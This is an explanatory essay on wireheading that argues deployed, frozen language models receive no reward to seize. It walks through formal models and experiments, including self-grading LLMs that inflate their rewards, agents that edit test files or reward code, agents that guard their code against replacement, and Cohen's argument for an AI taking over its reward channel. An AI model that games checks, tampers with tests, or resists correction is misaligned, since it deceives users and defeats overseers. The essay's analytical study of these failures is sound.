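# Why a deployed language model has no live reward signal to wirehead

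## What wireheading is, and how a language model is trained and then used

Wireheading is controlling one's own reward signal instead of achieving what the signal's designers meant it to measure. The word comes from experiments on rats with wires in their brains. Artificial intelligence researchers use it for a failure they expect of machines that learn from reward. A machine built to raise a number may find that the easiest way to do so is to change the number directly. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are shaped by reward during training, but their developers then release them in a form that no longer learns or receives reward. They do not closely match the machines described in most older writing on wireheading, which keep receiving reward for as long as they act.

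### The rats and the word

In the early 1950s James Olds, a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, began putting electrodes into the brains of rats to study an area that controls sleep. Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, taught him the technique. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir, reprints Olds's account of what followed. In one rat the electrode missed its target, and the rat kept going back to the corner of the box where it had received a mild shock. Olds and Milner published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). When Olds gave a rat a lever that switched on the current, the rat pressed it about once every five seconds. After half an hour the experimenter cut the current. The rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep, and a single free shock was enough to start it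 pressing again.

Olds (1958) measured the strength of the effect in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. When a pedal delivered no current to the brain, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay where they stood to look out of the box, and five times an hour or fewer after that. With current, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more, and to 7,000 for some electrode positions. Well-fed rats endured more pain in their feet crossing a grid to reach brain stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food would endure for a meal. One animal pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

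Retellings tend to go further than this. Yampolskiy (2014) writes in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* that the rats lost all interest in food, water and sleep and died early. But the 26-hour rat did sleep, and Olds found that animals with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down a great deal when they had the pedal all day. The pull was still very strong. In a test that Thompson's memoir also describes, a rat that had gone 24 hours without food stopped partway along a passage, where the shock came, and never reached the mash at the end.

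Olds also had hungry rats run a maze with the pedal at the far end. Their first run on the first day took over 100 seconds on average. By the fourth day, the first run took 12 seconds, although the rats had not yet felt a shock that day. They were running towards a reward they had learned to expect.

The word "wirehead" comes from a 1969 novella by the science fiction writer Larry Niven, where it means a person addicted to electric current in the brain's pleasure centre. Computer science had a similar case by 1983, when Douglas Lenat described Eurisko, a program that wrote its own rules of thumb and rated them by how much they contributed to discoveries. One rule reached almost the maximum rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program produced a highly valued conjecture. Lenat prevented such exploits by moving a small layer of code out of the program's reach.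 Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, retold this as an example of wireheading, and used "wirehead" for an AI that comes to value an internal indicator instead of the external thing it represents.

Aslanides (2016) later produced this failure deliberately in *AIXIJS*, by placing a simulated agent in a grid where one square dispensed reward and another let the agent modify itself. The agent searched for the dispenser until the self-modification square came within the six steps it could plan ahead, then went straight to that square instead. From then on, every input it received carried the maximum reward, and the agent stopped doing anything useful.

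### One coding task

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to program. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its attempts and the scores they earn. The task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The model receives the instruction and a folder of files, writes code, runs it, reads an error message, corrects the code and submits it. A program then runs ten tests on the submission and records 1 if all ten pass and 0 otherwise.

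That 1 or 0 is the reward, the number a training process assigns to a model's behaviour and uses to decide how to change the model's weights. The weights are the billions of numerical settings that determine what the network computes. The grader is whatever assigns the reward or score. In this task it is a test suite, but for an essay or advice it might be a person, another language model, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer.

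The policy is the rule that turns inputs into actions. For a language model, it is the neural network with its current weights. The model's actions are the text it produces, including any commands that run code. A percept is anything the agent receives as input, so the instruction, the files and the error message are all percepts. An episode is a set of actions that share one reward. Here the episode runs from the first word the model writes to the submission, and the single reward of 1 or 0 applies to all of it, including the false starts.

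In the classic theoretical work, the reward is part of the percept, so the agent observes its reward at each step as it would observe a thermometer. The median task doesn't require this. The 1 or 0 goes to the training program, and the model may never see it. If the model runs some tests itself halfway through and reads that nine have passed, that score is in its context, the text it is working from. The score is a percept and may well predict the reward, but reading it doesn't change the model's weights.

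### From pretraining to release

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gathers a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network is given a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any kind of writing.

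At this stage the network only predicts what people wrote. Nobody grades its own conduct, so there is no reward in the sense defined above. The network still learns a good deal about reward, because the text includes textbooks on reinforcement learning, papers about systems that got reward by cheating, and online arguments about whether future systems will do the same.

Developers usually then train the network on sample conversations, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions like it. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts many tasks, often several times each, and graders score the attempts. The training program changes the weights so that behaviour from high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. Early chatbots learned mostly from reward models that stood in for human raters. Developers have since added large collections of tasks with checkable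 answers, of which writing a median function is a very easy example.

At release, the developer saves the model's weights and either copies them to the servers that customers use or publishes them for download. The released model is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while people use it. The developer may keep training another copy, perhaps on records of customers' conversations, but that training produces a new set of weights for a later release.

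In an ordinary conversation with a frozen model, someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. Software on the server joins the question to the developer's standing instructions and passes the whole text to the network. The network computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one and appends it to the text. These steps repeat until the software picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The person tries the advice and writes back that it worked.

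Those words become part of the network's input, so they can affect its next reply, but they don't change its weights. If the person clicks a thumbs-up button, the company records the click and may use it in training a successor, but the network that gave the advice does not receive it. Some services keep notes about a customer and paste them into later conversations, where the notes are also input. No grader sends the network a score during any of this, and the next customer starts with exactly the same network.

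### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

Three terms for cheating at reward overlap, and authors define them differently. Reward hacking is the broadest and means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. A model hacks its reward if it guesses what the ten tests contain and submits a function that only looks up the expected answers, even though the tests run as written. The Next Web (2021) describes a well-known older case in which an AI player, rewarded for picking up items along a racetrack, circled endlessly to collect more of them and never finished the course. The article reports that some researchers call this wireheading, but by the definitions here it is only reward hacking, because the game counted the items correctly and the player did not tamper with the count.

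Reward tampering means altering the process that produces the reward, such as its code, inputs or records. For example, a model tampers with its reward if it edits the test file so that every test passes, whatever the function returns. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), lists three forms: rewriting the reward function's code, manipulating its inputs, and influencing the people whose feedback trains a reward model. It uses "wireheading" only for the first, which is narrower than the usage here. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) classes tampering with inputs as one of the ways to game a faulty reward function.

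Wireheading here means that a model takes control of its own reward signal. A model would be wireheading if it found the file where the training process stores its rewards and wrote a 1 there for every task, while leaving the functions it was asked for unwritten. That is a form of tampering, but not all tampering is wireheading. A model that deletes one awkward test and honestly solves the other nine has tampered, but it has hardly taken over its reward.

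Wireheading can also happen without tampering, if the designers let the model set its own reward. Africa and Ting (2025) deliberately set up this situation in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They trained two small language models on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were favourable, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news stories. In one version of the training, the model answered and then graded its answer between 0 and 1, and that grade was the reward. In a second version, the model also graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of the answer. A third version used the outside measure and no self-grading.

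A model that grades its own answers gets the most reward by always giving itself full marks. Full marks give it a reward of 1 every time, however bad the answer. Honest grading gives an average reward of at most *r*, which is below 1 because the model is imperfect. Each honest grade therefore loses at least 1 − *r* on average, and honesty now brings no later gain to make up the loss, because full marks will be just as available next time.

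The training results matched the calculation's prediction. On the summaries, the self-rewarding Llama model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its score on the outside measure stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the version without self-grading. On arithmetic, the other model, Mistral, inflated its grades but still got three quarters of the sums right.

Some of the inflation in the self-grades had nothing to do with reward. On summaries, the gap between self-grade and outside score was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward, and about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward. Part of the 0.55 gap probably comes from the outside measure, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary and gives even good summaries scores well below 1. Reward added the difference between the two gaps, about 0.37, which is still large. So language models can wirehead, at least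 small ones in a set-up that makes it this easy. But these models were in training, and the training program was adjusting their weights after each answer in proportion to the reward. If someone released the self-rewarding Llama model, it would presumably keep giving itself top marks because it had been trained to, but the marks would no longer change its weights.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, explained why the comparison with the rats is exact for a reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. The rat's own action sent current to its reward centre, and the agent's own action likewise raises its observed reward. Hibbard wrote that no such precise analogy is available for agents that have no reward signal. A released language model appears to be one of those agents, but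 reward did much to shape it, so the question remains whether it has anything left to wirehead.

The rats also raise the possibility that a frozen model might want reward and act to get it even when none is coming. In the maze, they ran for a shock they had not yet felt that day. At the lever, they gave up after a few tries once the current was off. A frozen model has been through many graded episodes and has read a lot about reward, but its weights will not change however many times it tries and gets no reward.

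## What the classic arguments for wireheading assume about reward

The theoretical case for wireheading comes from a handful of mathematical models. In each, an agent picks the action it expects to bring the most reward, and some available action brings reward without the intended work. The models differ in how many rewards the agent counts and how it gains control of the reward signal. How much of the argument applies to a deployed language model, which receives no reward, depends on these differences.

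### An agent that adds up its rewards

Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describes an agent that takes an action and receives an observation from its environment at every step. The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts by assigning a probability to every computer program that could be producing its observations, then discards the programs whose output doesn't match what it has seen. Ring and Orseau based it on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, which no real computer could run. They wanted an agent that is sure to find the best strategy so that they could study what that strategy would be.

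Two functions determine what the agent aims for. The utility function *u* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history *h*, which is everything the agent has done and observed so far. The horizon function *w* sets how much each future step counts. For a reinforcement learning agent, each observation *o* consists of a reward *r* and other information about the world. Its utility is the latest reward, so *u*(*h*) = *r*. Its horizon function gives full weight to every step up to *m* steps ahead and none to later steps.

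The agent then works out the value *v* of each action *a* with two equations:

*v*(*ha*) = Σ *ρ*(*o* | *ha*) · *v*(*hao*), summed over every possible observation *o*

*v*(*h*) = *w* · *u*(*h*) + the largest *v*(*ha*) over all actions *a*

The first equation defines an action's value as the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by the probability *ρ* of each observation. The second defines a history's value as the reward that has just arrived plus the value of the best next action. Suppose the agent looks two steps ahead, and one action will bring a reward of 0.2 and then 0.9, while another will bring 0.6 and then 0.3. The agent takes the first action because its total reward is 1.1 rather than 0.9, even though its immediate reward is lower.

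The task that the designers care about appears nowhere in these equations. It affects the agent only through the rewards that the environment sends.

### The delusion box and its threshold

Ring and Orseau next placed a delusion box between the agent and the world. Each action now has two parts, an ordinary action and a short program for the box. The box runs the program on the world's output and passes the result to the agent. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can send one that replaces the reward with 1 and leaves the other information alone. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and see the world as it is.

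The agent cannot be certain that the box exists, so it assigns this a probability *P*. It expects an average reward of r̄ without using the box. To determine when the agent will use the box, Ring and Orseau compare the least reward that using it could bring with the most that leaving it alone could bring.

If the agent tries the box and the box exists, the reward is 1. If there is no box, the worst case is a reward of 0. Trying is therefore worth at least *P*. If the agent leaves the box alone and the box exists, it earns r̄. If there is no box, the best case is a reward of 1. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most *P* · r̄ + (1 − *P*), which is the same as 1 − *P*(1 − r̄). The agent is sure to prefer the box once

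*P* > 1 − *P*(1 − r̄)

Moving the *P* terms to one side gives *P*(2 − r̄) > 1, and so

*P* > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The more reward an agent earns honestly, the more confident it must be in the box before using it. An agent that earns nothing honestly (r̄ = 0) will use the box once the probability *P* it assigns to the box exceeds 0.5. The threshold rises to about 0.67 at r̄ = 0.5 and about 0.91 at r̄ = 0.9.

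These figures are upper bounds on the probability at which the agent switches, and it may well switch sooner. Suppose honest work earns r̄ whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt earns 0. Trying is then worth *P* and working is worth r̄, so an agent with r̄ = 0.5 switches at one half instead of two thirds. If a failed attempt lost the agent no reward, any probability above zero would be enough. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent has already explored enough to make *P* as high as the argument needs, so their result covers what a well-informed agent does with a box but not how hard the box is to find.

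Agents can fake other quantities besides reward in this way. Ring and Orseau also considered an agent whose utility is 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and which halves the value of success for every step of delay. If it can fake the right observations in three steps but needs ten to actually reach the goal, it will use the box once *P* exceeds 2^(3 − 10), which is less than 1%. An agent that gets utility from predicting its inputs would use the box to feed itself predictable ones. Of the four agents in the paper, only the one that seeks knowledge of its environment mostly leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself.

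### Why the agent guards its code

So far the agent has nothing to lose by using the box, because nothing can happen to it. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. In the simplest case, the program can only be the original agent or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box report a reward of 0.

The agent keeps the box set to 1 while its original program runs, and the reward is 0 when the simpleton runs. Ring and Orseau compared this agent with one whose only task is to survive, and whose utility is 1 while its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The two agents therefore have the same utility at every step. They also look equally far ahead, so the same behaviour is best for both.

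Suppose the agent counts the next 100 rewards and foresees that someone will replace its code after 10 of them. It can expect a total of 10 if it does nothing and 100 if it prevents the replacement. The work it was built to do adds nothing to either total, because the box already supplies the maximum. Only threats to its code can lower its reward, so it puts all its effort into avoiding them.

The proof covers an agent that knows its environment perfectly, in a set-up where the faked reward hides no information about danger. Ring and Orseau expect real reinforcement learning agents to behave much the same way under reasonable circumstances. That seems plausible for an agent with a box and a long horizon. But the agent values survival only because more reward is coming. An agent that counted only the next reward would use the box and have no reason to protect the steps after that.

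### A single reward is enough

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) reduces the problem to one action followed by one reward. In its example, an agent plays chess, and a referee looks at the board and issues an inner reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A "self-delusion function" then turns the inner reward into the reward that the agent observes. The function returns the inner reward unchanged if the agent has left its sensors alone, but if the agent has rigged its sensor, it returns 1 whatever the referee decided.

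A reinforcement learning agent takes the action with the highest expected observed reward. If a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives −1, an agent that expects to win seven games in ten has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for playing and 1 for rigging the sensor. It therefore has an incentive to cheat even though the model includes no future rewards.

Everitt and Hutter also wrote a small program to check the theory. Its 20 states combined five inner states with four kinds of delusion, and rewards ranged from −3 to 3. The delusions kept the true reward, reversed its sign, fixed it at −3 or fixed it at 3. The reinforcement learning agent always chose a state that fixed the reward at 3. This confirms the theory's arithmetic but does little to show whether an agent would discover such a state by itself, since this one could move to any state and already had the observed reward for each.

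To avoid wireheading, Hibbard proposed an agent that maximises a utility computed from its model of the world. Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of controlling an agent by reward, so they tried treating reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. This change alone does not prevent wireheading. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth 1. A neutral result is worth 0 on both. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. A reported 1 after a loss fits only the second function, so the agent becomes certain that losing was the goal and counts its loss as a success.

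Their remedy forbids any action for which the agent's forecast of its reward disagrees with its beliefs about the utility function. In the example, the agent thinks there is one chance in three that a loss deserves a 1, but it is certain that the rigged sensor will report 1, so the rule forbids rigging the sensor. In most runs of the small program, this restriction left the agent with only honest states to choose from.

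### Rewards from a program that the agent can change

Everitt and Hutter, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, considered longer episodes in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised 2021). Their running example is an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area. The reward is the number of diamonds there times one setting, plus the number of rocks there times another. Each setting is either +1 or −1, and both start out wrong, so rocks earn reward and diamonds lose it. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also flip either setting itself by stepping on a particular square.

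An ordinary reinforcement learning agent does best by making both settings +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds. It maximises the rewards it will receive, and the reward function will compute each one using the settings in force at the time.

In the "current reward function" remedy, which the paper traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber, the agent imagines possible futures at each step and scores all of them with the reward function's current settings. If *S* is the state of the world and Θ stands for the settings, an agent at step *k* maximises the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₖ) over future steps *t*, instead of the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ). Changing a setting no longer helps by itself, because the agent scores the result with the settings from before the change.

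The result depends on what the agent assumes about its later behaviour. If it expects to follow whatever settings it has later, it protects its current ones, so in the grid it stays away from the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its current settings will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user. It walks past, the user corrects the settings, and the agent gathers diamonds as the designers intended. Neither design solves the separate problem of fake inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can add false diamonds to what it sees, like small pictures taped to a camera lens, and a reward function that relies on what the agent sees will count them.

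According to the paper, tampering can happen when the agent acts in the same environment in which the reward is computed. The clearest case, and the one the paper models, is an agent that learns about its surroundings and its rewards during deployment. The paper leaves offline training, in which an agent gathers data and learns from it in separate phases, for later work, but predicts that many of the results will carry over in some form.

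A language model learning to program fits the condition about the environment well, at least when the tests run on the same machine as its code. Using a frozen model is further from the paper's setting than training an agent offline, because an agent trained offline still learns from rewards.

### The message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) asked in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* what an agent would come to believe about where its reward comes from. Cohen explained their main example in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and software reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience which actions make the number rise.

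Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. Both predict the same rewards as long as nothing comes between the camera and the box.

The agent can run an experiment to tell the distal and proximal models apart. While the box shows 0.4, the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward is 1, the distal model is wrong. No such experiment could refute the proximal model, because every reward the agent gets comes through the camera. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The message is the reward, and the referent is the state of the world that people meant it to represent. A better measure of a good world would not help, because the box is already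 always right.

Their conclusion is that a sufficiently advanced agent would take control of its reward channel and protect it against everyone, with fatal results for people. Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so recognises when something is worth finding out.
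3. It has no large bias from the start against the idea that its goal concerns the physical signal.
4. Experiments that separate the two explanations cost it little.
5. An agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

Cohen defends the assumption about forming hypotheses by pointing to tasks in which an agent must use its score to learn what counts as success. The defense responds to critics who doubt that trained models pursue reward.

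He also names cases where the assumptions fail. An agent that has only ever played chess will probably assume that reward comes from winning. It would never test the alternative, that it is on Earth and a memory cell in some computer records the result, because that explanation is far more complicated. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may also skip the test, because it would take up too much of the time the agent cares about.

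The conclusion is so extreme because the agent plans over a long horizon. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen imagines an agent that is almost certain of full reward for the next million years. It would still take any action that cut the chance of losing that reward from one in a million to one in ten million, including building defences against comets. It would then compete with people who wanted the same resources for growing food.

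Cohen does not think the current-reward-function remedy removes this danger. He argues that such an agent would still gain power to secure the inputs its reward function scores highly. He also objects that the proposed fix for fake inputs requires the agent to already know its environment, and designers cannot give it that knowledge of the real world. The objection applies to general agents in open settings and does not affect the paper's result for its grid.

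### What the models have in common

In several of these models, wireheading requires much less than an agent that receives reward all its life.

| Model | Rewards that count | How the agent gains control |
|---|---|---|
| Ring and Orseau | Those within a fixed number of steps | It programs a delusion box |
| Everitt and Hutter | One | It alters its reward sensor |
| *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* | Those in a finite episode | It changes the reward function or that function's inputs |
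| Cohen and colleagues | Those over a long future | It controls what the camera sees |
| Africa and Ting | An endless series, with later rewards discounted | It grades its own answers |

Even an endless series of rewards may add nothing to the incentive to inflate a grade. Africa and Ting multiply each later reward by a further factor of *γ*, where 0 ≤ *γ* < 1, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − *γ*) in total, or 10 when *γ* is 0.9. But the minimum gain from inflating a grade, the 1 − *r* given earlier, does not depend on *γ*, so the result holds even at *γ* = 0, when only the next reward counts.

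A longer future gives an agent reasons to do more than cheat. Ring and Orseau's agent has a reason to guard its code, and Cohen's agent has a reason to fight off comets. The chess player in the one-step model has nothing left to defend after it rigs its sensor.

All the models require a reward that comes after the action and depends on it, and an agent that chooses its actions to maximise that reward. Some action must also bring more reward than doing the task as intended, and the agent must be able to predict that it will. Each remedy removes one of these conditions. Hibbard's agent and the current reward function agent maximise something other than the reward they will receive. Everitt and Hutter's restricted agent is not allowed to take the actions that would fake the reward.

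### Taking the reward out of the equations

A released language model receives no reward, and Ring and Orseau's equations show what follows when that term is missing. In the equations, the agent's utility is the latest reward, *u*(*h*) = *r*. Without reward, each observation contains only information, so the history contains no *r* and utility is undefined. The value of every action is then undefined too, so the agent can't pick the action with the highest value, as it is supposed to.

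One could repair the equations by setting utility to a constant *c* for every history. Every action at the last step the agent counts is then worth *c*. Every action one step earlier is worth 2*c*, because it brings *c* at once and another *c* at the next step. With *n* steps to count, every action is worth *nc*. If the agent counts ten steps and *c* is 0.5, then doing the task, sitting still, and reprogramming the delusion box are each worth 5.

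Ring and Orseau specify that their agent breaks ties lexicographically, taking whichever action comes first in a fixed order. With constant utility, every action ties, so the agent would take the same action at every step. It would use the box only if that action came first, and it would have no reason to protect its code, because the utility would be *c* whichever program was running. The one-step model gives the same result, since a single reward fixed at *c* makes every action worth *c*. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* mentions, as a related exception to its own argument, that an agent has no incentive to tamper if its reward function already gives every state the maximum.

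Having no reward channel is different from having one that always reads 0, because a delusion box could change that reading to 1. An agent with r̄ = 0 has the lowest threshold in Ring and Orseau's formula, and it is sure to use the box as soon as the box seems more likely than not. Actions tie only if none of them can change the utility. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a released model as an agent that keeps scoring zero and is looking for a way to do better.

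An agent can also keep reward as its goal after it stops seeing any. In an appendix to his essay, Cohen considers an agent that knows it will see no more rewards and maximises the reward it would get if they still came. It cannot test whether reward follows the box or the camera, because both explanations now predict the same observations, so the assumption that it can easily experiment fails. Cohen reasons that the agent would act on both explanations, in proportion to how likely it finds each. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, and also try to make the world better so that the number on the box went up.

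Cohen thinks designs of this kind might be safe, but he does not expect many developers to choose them, because he thinks agents that keep learning will be more capable. This agent could not exist in Ring and Orseau's equations, where the reward comes directly from the latest observation, so removing it from the observation also removes it from the goal.

Unlike the agent with constant utility, a frozen language model gives different advice about wine on a carpet than about ink. Its developers did not program it to compare expected rewards when it calculates a reply, so if the network does pursue reward, it must have learned to do so in training.

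## How reward acts in training, and why none reaches the model in use

Reward affects a language model only through changes to its weights, which the training program makes after the model has finished an answer.

### One change to the weights

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that adjust a policy directly from the scores of its attempts. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a short book on training language models, builds the whole family from a single update. In its simplest version, an algorithm named REINFORCE, the update has five steps:

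1. The training program gives the network a task *x*, and the network writes an answer *y*, one token at a time.
2. A grader gives the answer a reward *r*.
3. The program subtracts a baseline *b*, usually an average of the rewards for other answers. The difference, *r* − *b*, is the advantage.
4. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the logarithm of the probability of *y*. These slopes, one for each weight, make up the gradient.
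5. The program multiplies the gradient by the advantage and by a small number *α*, the learning rate, and adds the result to the weights.

If *θ* stands for the weights and *π*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the network answers *x* with *y*, then

change in *θ* = *α* · (*r* − *b*) · ∇ log *π*(*y* | *x*)

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make an answer with a probability of 0.01. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, which makes long answers manageable because the program can calculate the gradient token by token.

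The simpler algorithms apply the same advantage to every token, so if an attempt at a median function passes all ten tests, the update also makes any false starts in that attempt more likely. PPO uses an extra network to estimate a separate advantage for each token, and it limits how far one update can move the policy. OpenAI trained the original ChatGPT with a variant of PPO.

The choice of baseline also matters. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes a baseline that is the average of all rewards so far in training. Another method has the network attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others. Suppose two of four attempts at the median task pass. Each passing attempt then has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of 2/3, while each failing attempt has a baseline of 2/3 and an advantage of −2/3.

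If all four attempts pass, every advantage is 0 and the weights don't change. Once a model had rigged the tests to give every attempt a 1, they would no longer change its weights. Ring and Orseau's agent values an endless run of 1s above everything else, but in this kind of training such a run has no effect on the model.

### Two answers and one reward

Suppose a network can give only two answers to a question, A and B. It computes a number called a logit for each, and the probability of A is

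*π*(A) = *e*^(logit of A) / (*e*^(logit of A) + *e*^(logit of B))

Both logits start at 0, so each answer has a probability of 50%. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat the two logits as the network's only weights. The update then becomes a rule that McGill University's lecture slides *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) derive in full. When the network gives answer A, the slope of log *π*(A) is 1 − *π*(A) for A's logit and −*π*(B) for B's.

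The network answers A and the grader assigns a reward of 1. With a baseline of 0.5 and a learning rate of 1, the program calculates

new logit of A = 0 + 1 · (1 − 0.5) · (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

new logit of B = 0 − 1 · (1 − 0.5) · 0.5 = −0.25

The probability of A is now *e*^0.25 / (*e*^0.25 + *e*^−0.25), or about 62%. If the network answers A again and the baseline stays at 0.5, a second reward of 1 raises the probability to about 71%.

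If the network had instead answered B at the start and the reward had been 0, the advantage would have been −0.5, so B's logit would have fallen by 0.25 and A's would have risen by 0.25. The probability of A would again be about 62%, so a failure can change the network as much as a success. A reward of 5 with a baseline of 4.5 would have had the same effect as a reward of 1 with a baseline of 0.5, because the update depends only on the difference between reward and baseline.

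On average, this update raises the expected reward. Since A earns 1 and B earns 0, the expected reward equals *π*(A). Its slope with respect to A's logit is *π*(A) · (1 − *π*(A)). At the start, this slope is 0.25, which equals the program's change to the logit.

The program can do this without any information about how the grader works. Lambert's derivation splits the probability of an episode into the network's choices and the environment's responses. The responses depend on what the network did, but the rules that produce them do not contain the network's weights, so their slopes are zero and they drop out of the gradient. The grader contributes only a number, so a 1 for correct code and a 1 for an edited test file enter the formula in the same way.

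### The same network after release

Suppose the developer stops training when the probability of A is 62% and releases the network. A thousand people ask the question, each in a new conversation, and everyone who gets A clicks the thumbs-up button. The next person still has a 62% chance of getting A.

Once the model is in use, nobody runs the update, which has the same effect as setting the learning rate to 0. A's logit is then 0.25 + 0 · (*r* − *b*) · (1 − *π*(A)), which equals 0.25 for any reward *r*.

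According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not update the weights of an existing model, and gives any new version a new identifier. It sometimes changes the software around the model, such as the safety classifiers and the code that picks tokens, so a customer may notice small differences in behaviour even though the weights are the same.

Researchers are looking for ways to let released models keep learning. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as "largely static" and proposed a phase in which they could absorb new facts. In *Infinite-Parameter LLMs*, Hernández-Lobato (2026) proposed a second network that would use the current conversation to temporarily adjust the language model's weights.

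In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model with 27 billion parameters read its graded answers to practice problems, inspect its weights, and write new values for some of them. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the copy that did the editing kept its original weights throughout each session, and the edits affected only the test runs it requested. The researchers also blocked gradients, so the model read its scores but no reward acted on the weights through the update rule.

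### Three claims that come apart

People often say that a released model gets no reward. This could mean that nobody computes a training reward, that the network doesn't take the reward as an input, or that the weights don't change. All three are true in an ordinary conversation, but in other settings some can be true while others are false.

| Setting | Does anyone compute a training reward? | Does the network read it? | Do the weights change? |
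|---|---|---|---|
| Ring and Orseau's agent | Yes, at every step | Yes | It has no weights |
| The median task in training | Yes, at the end | Usually not | Yes, afterwards |
| Africa and Ting's self-rewarding models | Yes | The model writes it | Yes, afterwards |
| An ordinary conversation with a released model | No | No | No |
| A released coding agent that reads test results | No | It reads a score that is not a training reward | No |
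| A conversation that the developer grades later | Yes, later | No | Only in a later version |

If nobody computes a reward, the model has no reward signal to seize. In the conversation about wine on a carpet, there is no sensor to rig and no file where the model could write a reward of 1. Literal wireheading is therefore not a concern, but a released coding agent could still edit a user's test file so that broken code passes. That could mislead the user even though no reward depends on it.

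Even during training, the network doesn't receive the reward as input. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) defines the input at each step as the prompt plus the text the network has written so far, and the reward model runs only after the response is complete. The reward therefore can't influence the answer it scores. The code in Lambert's lecture slides uses rewards only to weight the log-probabilities of finished answers.

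This removes the worry that a model will discover reward during an episode and work to get more of it, as Olds's rats did at the lever. It also rules out Cohen's experiment with the sheet of paper in front of the camera, which requires the agent to see what reward follows. But reward hacking can still happen in training without the model discovering reward. An attempt that edits the test file gets a reward of 1 whether or not the network ever receives that reward as input, and the update makes such edits more likely.

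In training, rewarding one edit to a test file makes the next more likely, just as the probability of A rose from 50% to 62% and then to 71%. After release the weights are fixed, so an agent that gets away with such an edit doesn't become more likely to try it with the next customer. It also doesn't unlearn the habit. If training left it with a 5% chance of editing the tests in some situation, the chance is still 5% after a million uses.

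Developers usually leave the reward out of the model's input, but they could include it. Some researchers have trained networks that read rewards and keep responding to them after their weights are frozen.

### Ringer's dogs

Sam Ringer's essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) argues that everyday language hides how this kind of training works. People often compare reinforcement learning to giving a dog a biscuit when it sits. The dog likes biscuits, so it learns to sit to get more. Ringer instead compares it to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the ones that don't. "No dog ever gets given a biscuit," but after enough generations the dogs sit on command.

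Ringer concludes that reward selects behaviour and does not act as an incentive. He applies this to an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent in the video game CoinRun for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran right. This is easier to explain if training selected whatever led the agent to the coin than if the agent wanted the coin during training, because "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same rewards.

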